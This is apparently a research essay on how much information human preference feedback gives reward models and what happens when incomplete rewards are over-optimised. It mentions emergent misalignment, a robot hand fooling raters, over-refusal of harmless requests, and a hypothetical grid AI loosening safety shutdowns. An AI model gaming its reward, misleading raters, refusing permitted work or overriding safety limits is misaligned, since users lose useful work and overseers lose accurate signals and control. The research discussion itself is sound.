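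Emergent misalignment shows that a model can learn what people value and still act against it. GPT-4o could produce stereotypically villainous answers only because it had learned what people consider villainous. Fine-tuning on insecure code changed the model's behaviour but presumably removed little of that knowledge. GPT-4.1, which is more capable and has probably learned at least as much about human values, behaved badly more often than GPT-4o.

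The skill experiments therefore support less than they seem to. If a base model already has a concept of human values, pointing a reward at it takes little information, perhaps only a handful of bits. But the model also has concepts of what impresses people, what flatters them and what a hurried rater will click on, and pointing a reward at these may take just as little. The prior that matters is the probability that training will settle on one of these concepts rather than another, and a test of moral knowledge doesn't measure that probability.

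Comparisons can also push a good prior in the wrong direction. One example is the raters who preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Suppose a learner's prior saves it three bits by starting it at odds of 8 to 1 that people want working links rather than ones that merely look authoritative. If the learner assumes that each label is right 84% of the time, every label in favour of a dead link divides those odds by 5.25. After two such labels, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 against the truth, so the prior can't protect the learner from raters who all make the same mistake.

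A developer could adapt Christian and colleagues' method to find some of the gaps. The developer would train reward models from several base models on the same comparisons, find the questions on which their scores differ, and ask people to compare answers to those questions. This would collect human judgments where the scores depend on the prior rather than the data. It would miss any error that all the base models share, and they may share many because they learned from much of the same text.

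## How much do explanations, rankings and ratings add?

A developer who suspects that a reward model is wrong about something can ask people to rank several answers, mark how much better one is, score separate qualities, or give their reasons, instead of only choosing between two answers. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information. The other formats can give more because the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible replies.

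| Form of answer | Possible replies | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 2 | 1 |
| Strength of preference on a five-point scale | 5 | 2.3 |
| Best and worst of four answers | 12 | 3.6 |
| Full ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 |
| Scores from 1 to 5 on three attributes | 125 | 7.0 |
| Full ranking of nine answers | 362,880 | 18.5 |

Real replies fall short of these limits for the same reasons that real comparisons fall short of one bit.

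### Rankings

A ranking of $K$ answers has $K!$ possible orders, so it carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. It also implies a result for each of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or six pairs for four answers. Six independent yes-or-no results could combine in 64 ways, but only 24 of those match a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Noise lowers the information further. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings is the Plackett-Luce model. In this model, a rater picks each answer as her favourite with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is that answer's score, then picks from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. Suppose four poems have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the learner doesn't know which poem has which score. A ranking then supplies about 1.4 bits, instead of the 4.6 it would supply without noise. Counting its six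 implied results as separate comparisons would give about 2.2 bits, which is about 50% too high.

Rankings can still be a good use of a rater's time if raters spend most of it reading. Comparing the same four poems as two separate pairs would supply about 0.7 bits, half as much as ranking them. A ranking also shows which preferences the same person holds, as the three-way choices between curries did.

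A less demanding option is to ask only for the best and the worst. The annotators for *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) saw four items at a time and picked the two extremes. Their picks settle five of the six pairs, all but the order of the middle two, but they carry at most 3.6 bits rather than five because there are only 12 possible replies. According to earlier work that the paper cites, about $2N$ such questions give reliable scores for $N$ items. For 100 items, that means 200 questions, compared with 4,950 to ask about every pair.

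### How much better?

Rating how strong a preference is can help a learner decide which labels to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers from an assistant that uses stored information about them, and rated each preference on a five-point scale. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, and were less consistent about answers they had called only slightly better. The researchers therefore tested reward models only on strong preferences.

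The measured gains from asking people to mark the strength of their preferences are small. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained a reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in score, using a dataset in which four crowdworkers judged each pair and marked their preference as clear or slight. Using these marks raised the model's result on a standard test by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, a difference that could easily be chance. Using the agreement among the four crowdworkers as the measure of strength raised it by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement can only be measured if several people judge every pair, so the larger gain comes from better use of repeated labels rather than a richer answer from one person.

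Response time might reveal how strong a preference is without giving raters extra work, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong one. This should help most when the gap between two answers is large. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better answer 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10, so it takes many choices to tell these gaps apart. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves that, for linear rewards, the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. The proof assumes a particular model of how people decide. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment, response time was a poor signal, perhaps because the crowdworkers also had to mark strength, judge separate categories and write justifications.

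Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, measured strength of preference in money by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, all about hypothetical payments. A learner can use these amounts to weigh correcting a dangerous medical error against making two small improvements in style. Zhao and colleagues' example of two users shows why the order of answers alone can't settle such trade-offs.

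This study also comes close to comparing the two methods at equal rater time. The labelers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than making a plain choice. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, which made it feasible to ask labelers which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain choices. Over three prompts, plain choices would not have saved enough time for even one more comparison.

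In ordinary chatbot training, using the amounts changed which preferences the model got right more than how many it got right. The model trained on amounts matched the labelers' preference on 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% for the model trained on plain choices. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by its amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style, the model trained on amounts did worse, with 55.6% against 66.7%.

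A finer scale doesn't always help. In a user study for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people taught a robot either with a sliding scale or by choosing between two motions, with "about equal" as a third option. The learned rewards did not differ significantly between the two methods, and people found choosing slightly but consistently easier.

### Scores for single answers

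A score for a single answer can show whether the answer is good by an absolute standard, which a comparison can't. But people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both by comparing pairs and by scoring single items from 1 to 5. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The annotators' rankings agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they scored single items.

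A score also carries less information when annotators mostly use the ends of the scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators scored research questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding, and over 85% of their scores were a 1 or a 5. Such scores carry at most about 1.7 bits each, or 5.1 bits for the three attributes, compared with 7.0 if all five scores were equally common. The total is even lower if the attributes are correlated, for instance if questions that show effort also tend to cite evidence.

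Ratings and comparisons can make up for each other's weaknesses. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, simulated a rater who judged 100 items with a fixed amount of effort. In one set-up, a rating was a simple "good" or "bad" and a comparison took eight times as much effort. The learner used the ratings to find promising items, then used the remaining effort to compare them. With the largest amount of effort, either form alone gave a correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores, and a mixture gave more than 0.9. Any split that gave each form at least 10% of the effort did about equally well.

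The mixture worked because ratings take little effort, and comparisons can then separate the best items, which all get the same rating of "good". Fageot and colleagues chose conditions that favour the mixture, including a measure of accuracy that gives far more weight to the best items. When ratings and comparisons took the same effort and all items counted equally, the mixture had no advantage. A developer would therefore need to know how much effort each form of answer takes and which errors matter most.

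### What a reason adds

None of these forms records why a rater chose an answer. Suppose answer A scores higher than answer B on 16 attributes, such as warmth, detail and humour, and exactly one of them decides the rater's choice. The learner assigns equal probability to each attribute being the decisive one, and to the rater wanting more or less of it. That gives 32 equally likely hypotheses, or five bits of uncertainty.

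If she picks A, she must want more of the decisive attribute. This leaves 16 hypotheses, so the choice gives one bit. If she adds "because it was warmer", only one hypothesis remains, so her explanation gives another $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.

To get the same four bits from comparisons, the learner would need four more perfectly reliable choices, each between answers that divide the remaining attributes in half. Ordinary labels supply 0.20 to 0.36 bits each, so it would need 11 to 20 of them. The explanation supplies less information if the learner can partly predict it. If the learner had already put half of its probability on one attribute and spread the rest evenly over the others, an explanation would supply about three bits on average.

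A longer explanation doesn't necessarily reveal more about values. "Because it was warmer" and a paragraph that makes the same point both supply four bits. At up to 16 bits per token, a 50-token paragraph could in principle carry up to 800 bits, but most of them would concern the rater's phrasing. A learner can extract even the four bits only if it can already interpret "warmer", as a language model can after pretraining.

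In an explanation, a rater can also mention attributes on which the two answers don't differ. If neither answer draws on her faith, her choice can't show that she wants one that does, but she can write "I wish one of these had mentioned prayer". This may be the most valuable use of explanations, because the lack of variation between answers severely limits existing datasets. But raters can only mention things they notice are missing.

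### Letting raters name the attributes

One way to use reasons in training is to let raters decide which attributes to compare. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), raters watched two videos of a robot attempting the same task, named how the attempts differed, such as in speed or carefulness, and said which attempt was better on each attribute. A reward model learned to score an attempt on any attribute described in words. The researchers then trained the robot's controller on the separate scores, so that they could later direct it to aim for high scores on all of them.

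When the robot had to move toast to a plate with a spatula, one attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another might deliver the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic. An overall choice between them is hard to make and interpret. For this task, annotators made 1,477 judgments on 295 pairs, about five per pair, using 41 different labels. The attributes they judged also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first noted whether it made each fold, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment.

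Across four tasks with a real robot, the freeform method outperformed the next-best one by an average of 38 percentage points. Part of this gap could come from having five times as many labels, so the simulated experiments are more informative. In those, Torne and colleagues included a version that learned from overall choices but had as many choices as the freeform method had judgments.

| Training data | Rearranging objects (success rate) | Nut on right peg (throughput) | Nut on left peg (throughput) |
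|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choices, same number of pairs | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Overall choices, same number of judgments | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Freeform judgments | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

The freeform method's lead over the version with equal judgments is within the margin of error on the first task but large on the other two. The robot had seen fast demonstrations only for the left peg, but separate scores for speed and position let it combine fast movement with the right peg. It could also switch pegs without more training.

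How the controller used the scores also mattered. When the researchers averaged the scores from the same kind of reward model and trained the controller with a different method, the success rate on the first task was only 0.18. So the extra information helps only if later training can use it.

Freeform labels took about 50% less time each, because people could make several judgments after watching the videos once. Making five judgments about a pair would still take more than twice as long as making a single choice. This method would help developers most when options take a long time to watch or read but each judgment is quick.

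### Correcting a model's conclusions in words

A system can also propose the reasons itself and let people correct them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense them into ten named attributes. These included emotional depth and humour for films, and privacy and respect for tradition for moral dilemmas. The researchers matched each name to a direction in the 4,096 numbers that another model uses to represent an option. They then learned each person's weights on the ten directions from 20 choices.

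In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, some participants made choices without giving reasons. For them, the ten named attributes predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. This gain came from the language model's prior knowledge of what usually matters in such choices. The names may not have been essential, since ten directions from principal component analysis did about as well on films, though less well on dilemmas.

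After each choice, other participants saw three conclusions about their preferences, such as that they love emotional depth, and could correct them. One group could keep or remove each conclusion, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. The table shows how much these corrections improved accuracy over using the named attributes alone.

| Kind of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
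|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Choose one of five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The participants who could keep or remove conclusions gave 60 yes-or-no responses on top of 20 choices, which raised the maximum information they could supply from 20 bits to 80. The gain in accuracy was modest by comparison, perhaps because many of the conclusions were easy to predict or hard to judge. The advantage of corrections was largest after only a few choices and shrank as participants made more, so corrections may suit a system that has to learn one person's preferences quickly.

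### Written feedback as a direction

Explanations can also guide changes to an answer directly, without training a reward model. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, present this as a way to get more information than the single bit in a pairwise judgment. In their method, which doesn't change any model's weights, a language model proposes a new version of a text, and an evaluator compares it with the best version so far and writes down what to improve. The language model reads the accumulated comments before it tries again. If the new version wins, it becomes the best one and the list of comments is cleared.

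Lee and colleagues tested this on three kinds of text. The first was code that draws pictures, such as a unicorn. GPT-5-mini judged the pictures for styles like realism and stained glass. After five rounds, the pictures won at least 80% of comparisons in nearly every setting against those from a model given the judge's full criteria at the start.

The second was the instructions people write for language models. On four tasks with the model Qwen3-8B, the method scored 60.0, 38.8, 60.0 and 90.9. GEPA, a specialised method that also uses written reflection, scored 62.3, 38.6, 52.3 and 91.9. Reinforcement learning with the same number of trials scored 43.3, 35.9, 38.7 and 86.7. With GPT-4.1 mini, the method scored close to GEPA on three tasks but well below it on the fourth (85.7 against 94.5).

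The third was molecules written as strings of characters. Software estimated how well each molecule would bind to a protein and how suitable it would be as a drug. For all six proteins, the best molecule after 1,000 steps scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of about 260,000 compounds, and for three of them it scored higher than every compound in the database. On one protein, PPARG, the best molecule scored 10.19, compared with 9.49 for the best competing method and 8.35 for REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method.

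These are strong results, but they don't isolate the value of written comments, because the main comparisons don't include the same procedure without the comments. For molecules, the feedback also included chemical measurements and similar known compounds, which would help any method able to read them. TextGrad, another method that uses written feedback, did worse than several methods that don't. Lee and colleagues attribute this to TextGrad using only the latest molecule instead of the accumulated history.

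Lee and colleagues also offer an idealised argument about the number of dimensions, $d$. If each comment points on average towards improvement, the shortfall after $N$ steps is at most $(1-\alpha)^N$ of the original, where $\alpha$ doesn't depend on $d$. If a method instead samples $N$ options at random and keeps the best, its shortfall shrinks no faster than $N^{-2/d}$. With 100 dimensions, halving the shortfall would take $2^{50}$ times as many samples, about a million billion.

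That contrast understates how efficient comparisons can be. A learner can use earlier answers to choose its next comparison instead of searching at random, and the number of questions in Ge and colleagues' method grows only slightly faster than $d$. The argument also assumes that comments point in the right direction, which in a high-dimensional space requires the commenter to know which of the many possible changes matter.

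The experiments are about improving texts and molecules, not learning values. The evaluator was a model or a piece of software that already contained the standard to meet. If people were the evaluators, their comments might improve one answer efficiently without showing what they would want in a different situation.

### How much a short description keeps

A developer might instead want a description of a person's values that applies to many situations. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how well such descriptions predict people's ratings. A language model read some of a rater's past ratings and wrote a short profile of the values behind them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model used the profile to predict the rater's other ratings.

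They defined the usable information in a description $g$ of a rater as

$$I = H(\text{ratings} \mid \text{questions}) - H(\text{ratings} \mid \text{questions}, g),$$

where each $H$ is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that a trained model gives to the actual rating. The difference is how much less surprising the ratings become once the model has the description. It depends on the model, because information that a model can't use doesn't count.

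On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the past ratings the model used to write them. These datasets cover political opinions, hate speech, toxic conversations and moral judgments, although the "raters" in the last are individual values and duties, not people. Demographic details such as age and religion added little except on political opinions, where party and ideology were highly predictive.

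Very coarse descriptions sometimes kept much of the information too. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into two groups with one profile each, the profiles kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% about political opinions, even though recording each person's group takes at most one bit. On hate speech and moral judgments, even eight groups kept much less. How much a few bits can capture about a person's views therefore depends on whether people's disagreements follow a few common patterns.

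A profile that a model writes from someone's ratings can't contain more information about her than the ratings do. It can make that information easier to use, because the model combines the ratings with what it knows about people. She can also inspect and correct the profile, and her corrections could add information. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own, but their experiments didn't test this.

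### Do people know their own reasons?

All these uses of explanations depend on whether people can report why they chose something. Movva and colleagues note that people struggle to describe their reasoning accurately, citing a 1977 paper by psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. For example, a rater might choose an answer because it is longer but sincerely say they chose it because it is more helpful.

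Explanations would still have considerable value if raters made random mistakes. If a rater names the decisive attribute out of 16 60% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the others at random, her explanation still supplies about 1.5 bits. Mistakes that many raters share are worse. If everyone calls length "helpfulness", more explanations will make the learner more confident in the wrong attribute, as happened with the broken web addresses.

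Some people who compared answers for Community Alignment also explained why they preferred one. Movva and colleagues used 5,000 of these answer pairs to check the features, or differences between answers, that their autoencoder had found without seeing any explanations. A language model judged whether each explanation matched any of the roughly four features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it was given four inactive features instead.

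The gap of 27 points is good evidence that the explanations usually refer to real differences between the answers and aren't generic remarks. It doesn't show that those differences caused the choices, because a rater who chose for one reason and then looked for a respectable one would also name a real difference. The 60.4% figure isn't an accuracy rate for raters either, since many explanations were short or vague, the features don't cover every difference, and a third of explanations matched features that weren't active.

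A better test is whether a stated reason helps to predict the same person's other choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments tested this, with mixed results. People's corrections improved predictions of their choices in moral dilemmas. In the film experiment, people kept or removed conclusions about their tastes. They clearly preferred the resulting summary to the uncorrected one, but it predicted their choices no better, so people can endorse a description of their values that doesn't match what they do.

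A person's description of her values may be right even when her choices conflict with it. She may say that she values serious films and still pick a comedy when she is tired, and an assistant might do well to respect the stated value. But a developer who relies on explanations has to decide whether her words or her choices should prevail in such cases, and can't settle that by counting bits.

### Interviews

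An interviewer can explore such conflicts by asking what someone meant. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive prompts, including the question about abortion. The chatbot asked what an AI system should consider when it answers, and turned each person's replies into a "values card" listing the criteria they would use. Participants then said which of two cards was wiser in a given situation. These judgments form a "moral graph", in which links lead from values judged less wise to those judged wiser.

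Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Some values that came from relevant experience, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, rose to the top, although nobody had defined in advance who counted as an expert. Participants also said they finished with a clearer idea of what was important to them.

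That last result may mean that the interview helped people express values they already had, or that it led them to form new ones in the chatbot's words. People could feel well represented in either case, and the films experiment shows that they can approve of a summary that doesn't predict their choices. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to later work, so their study doesn't test whether the values would lead to better answers.

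The second stage still uses pairwise comparisons, and each provides at most one bit of information. But people choose between general criteria that express different values, instead of between single answers. A judgment that one criterion is wiser than another can apply to many conversations, while a choice between two poems may reveal little more than a person's taste in poetry.

Interviews take longer than comparisons but may supply more information in the same amount of time. As a rough calculation, if an interview takes 15 minutes and a comparison takes one, the same person could make 15 comparisons instead, which would supply at most 3 to 5 bits. An interview that reliably picks out one value from 40 equally likely ones would supply about 5.3 bits.

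The larger cost comes from covering many situations. Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants earned about $16 an hour on moral dilemmas. At that rate, 500 interviews of 15 minutes would cost $2,000. Holding 500 interviews on each of a thousand topics would cost $2 million, four times the cost of the data contract that Lambert treats as small.

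## What happens when a reward with undetermined dimensions is optimised?

Any reward model trained on human feedback will be wrong about some answers. How much these errors matter depends on how developers use the scores. Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it greatly overrates one answer in a thousand. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the fault would barely lower the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. But if an assistant writes 1,000 answers and sends the user the one with the highest score, the user gets an overrated answer about 63% of the time, and almost always if the assistant writes 10,000.

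Reinforcement learning has a similar effect and can favour kinds of answers that raters never compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised assistant's answers. For example, in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), assistants that gave harmlessness a heavy weight refused to describe the health benefits of yoghurt, and a harmlessness reward model for HH-RLHF scored these refusals highly. A second reward model, which the researchers had not used to train the assistants, penalised them.

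### Ten goods, seven of them rewarded

Suppose that value depends on the amounts of ten goods, which share ten units of a resource. At first each good has half a unit, and five units are unused. The learned reward omits three of the goods, perhaps because they never varied in the training pairs. A strong optimiser will divide all ten units equally among the other seven, about 1.43 units each, and leave nothing for the three.

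If true value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, the best division gives each good one unit and has a value of 10. The optimiser's division has a value of $7\sqrt{10/7}$, or about 8.4. If true value is the product of the amounts, the best division has a value of 1 and the optimiser's has a value of 0.

| Division of the resource | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, half a unit each | 7.1 | 0.001 |
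| Best division, one unit each | 10 | 1 |
| Reward covers only seven goods | 8.4 | 0 |
| Reward covers all ten, but gives three of them half the right weight | 9.7 | 0.63 |

In the square-root case, more of one good can make up for less of another, as films can partly replace books. In the product case, no amount of one good can make up for having none of another, as food can't replace air. The reward lacks the same three weights in both cases, or about 10 bits at 3.3 bits per weight. Optimising it loses 16% of the possible value in the square-root case and all of it in the product case, so a developer can't use the number of missing bits to predict the harm.

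The last row of the table shows what can happen if pretraining gives the reward model rough estimates of the weights (exponents, in the product case) that comparisons leave undetermined. Even half the right weight prevents most of the loss, but a tenth would leave only 0.02 in the product case.

### When an incomplete reward is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about incomplete objectives. They describe the world as a list of attributes and assume people want more of each. A resource limit restricts the possible combinations of attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. The reward increases with every attribute it covers but omits at least one.

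If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the reward leaves out must be at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could lower one of them further to increase an attribute that the reward covers. For this reason, three goods end at zero in both versions of the ten-goods example.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this is ruinous. Write $U(s)$ for the true value of a state $s$, and $C(s)\le 0$ for the resource limit. Optimising any incomplete reward of this kind eventually pushes true value down to any level $u$ we care to name, or below it, if

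- the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and $U(s)\ge u$ is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$, and
- the minimum of an attribute that the reward leaves out is low enough.

The compactness condition roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the state either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails without this condition.

The product case meets both conditions if we measure each good by the logarithm of its amount and value by the logarithm of the product. As an amount approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and the limited resource can't raise the other goods enough to compensate. The square-root case doesn't meet the compactness condition, because a good's logarithm can fall without limit while the total value stays above 8.

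The result also depends on the condition on minimums. If every good had to stay at or above a tenth of a unit, optimising the seven would leave a product of about 0.01, which is 1% of the maximum possible but ten times the starting value.

An incomplete reward can also help at first and do harm later. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, a website's recommendations affect advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Rewarding only revenue and engagement initially increases total value, because diversity and well-being start high and reducing them slightly loses little value. As the system reduces them further, total value falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

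### Two quantities measured in bits

Researchers often measure the strength of optimisation by how far it moves a model's policy, the probabilities with which the model gives its possible answers. The distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the new policy $\pi$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log_2\big(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ over answers $y$ from the new policy. If every answer the new model gives is eight times as likely as it was before, the divergence is 3 bits.

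Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, known as best-of-$n$, moves a policy by at most

$$\log_2 n-\frac{n-1}{n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

For 1,000 answers this is 9.97 − 1.44, or about 8.5 bits. Researchers commonly treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper limit. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If a model can only answer yes or no, and starts with equal chances of each, selection can move it by at most one bit, however many answers it writes.

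Bits of feedback measure how much a learner has found out about people's values, while KL divergence measures how unusual a model's answers have become. Although both are in bits, we can't subtract one from the other or conclude that 30,000 bits of feedback are enough for 30,000 bits of optimisation. Suppose a user is equally likely to want answers in English or in French, and the model writes in French one time in a million. If she asks for French, her request supplies one bit of feedback, but following it moves the policy by about 20 bits on every prompt. A thousand bits of feedback might only confirm that the model's usual answers are good, in which case the policy needn't move at all. A reward made of random numbers contains no feedback, but optimising it with best-of-1,000 can still move a policy by 8.5 bits.

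Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the two quantities are related in a simple model. They treat the true values of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true value is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

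Here $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the learner has no information about the rest. The best of $2M$ draws from a bell curve is only about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above the average.

Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons could support a divergence of only about 13 nats, or 19 bits. Optimising further would not raise the limit on the gain. The model understates how much can be learned, though, because in it a comparison of two answers gives no information about any other answer, even one with the same attributes.

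### Does more preference data delay the decline?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is an early, careful study of what happens when optimisation goes too far. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without noise, and the researchers trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers for the trained models' scores and checked the answers' gold scores.

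As optimisation increased, gold scores rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ they followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal spread, then on average half of any gain in the score is real. Optimisation would then still raise true value, but by less than it raises the score. True value falls only if the relationship between score and value changes. Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to give them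 higher scores, and optimisation then produces answers longer than anyone wants. Cao similarly expects that once a system has used up the useful signal in its feedback, further optimisation will tend to fit the feedback's quirks.

Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but using four times as much new data helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

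Methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. A correction for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues have since measured the effect of data over a wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For 128 new prompts, they used each reward model to choose among up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest average gold score it reached. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts. For the smallest reward model, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with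 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Growth with $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (99.0%), so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for this exact formula. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

More preference data therefore helps, but with strongly diminishing returns. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit on the gain by only 37%. The theory also implies that more data delays the decline, since the amount of optimisation worth doing grows with $\ln(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from at most about ten times as many answers. The experiments give better evidence about how high the peak is than about how much optimisation it takes to reach it.

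### Comparing the answers that optimisation produces

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised assistant's answers, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Bai and colleagues did this for their assistant. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested it over four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the current assistant gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the larger model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised a new assistant.

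After one round, gold scores collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below the starting level. (Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-$n$, which would need about $10^{87}$ answers to get that far.) After four rounds, assistants that restarted from the original model each round kept positive scores at high divergence. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best, but using only the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse. The latest round had no more comparisons than the first, so it matters which answers people compare as well as how many.

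Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Assistants whose training continued from the previous round's optimised model, instead of restarting, often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

The gold model in these experiments was right by definition, whereas human raters can miss what is wrong with an answer. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. New comparisons would reinforce that behaviour if the raters still couldn't see that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

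New feedback must also arrive before the damage becomes irreversible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining value by repeatedly updating an incomplete reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most, provided the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the reward. In the ten-goods example, someone could notice the three goods shrinking and add them to the reward, but this wouldn't help if those goods had already reached zero and couldn't be restored.

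### Staying close to the base model

The usual penalty on moving far from the base model limits optimisation, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason for doing this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that however few bits of information a reward contains about true value, weakly optimising a suitable reward can give better results than acting without any information, provided that the optimiser is weak enough and some uninformed ways of acting are better than others.

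They also prove that a very capable optimiser may need a reward with an enormous number of bits. They give the example of an AI system that manages software for an electricity grid and gets a reward for reducing outages. It could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce outages until a catastrophic one occurred. Its designer could forbid this trick, but a capable system might find a great many others.

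By their theorem, a safe reward needs at least $D/p$ bits of information. Here $p$ is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. $D$ measures, in bits, how much better an acceptable result is than the result of optimising a meaningless reward. For example, if an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and a meaningless reward leads to about 0.01, $D$ is 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the reward then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or 6.5 to 12 million labels at the rates we estimated earlier. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the reward has to be right about a very large number of them.

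This comes close to proving the last two steps of the one-bit argument, but it assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of all the others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would stay very large, but they still assume that the groups are independent of each other. By contrast, a weighted sum of a thousand known attributes could need only about 3,300 bits. The theorem also covers only rewards fixed in advance, so it leaves open whether a system that keeps learning people's preferences could avoid the problem.

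Limiting optimisation keeps an assistant close to its base model, so the assistant also keeps that model's faults, including any bias in its values. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits often prevent a model from learning much of what it could. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping the training early, and didn't produce better answers for a given amount of divergence.

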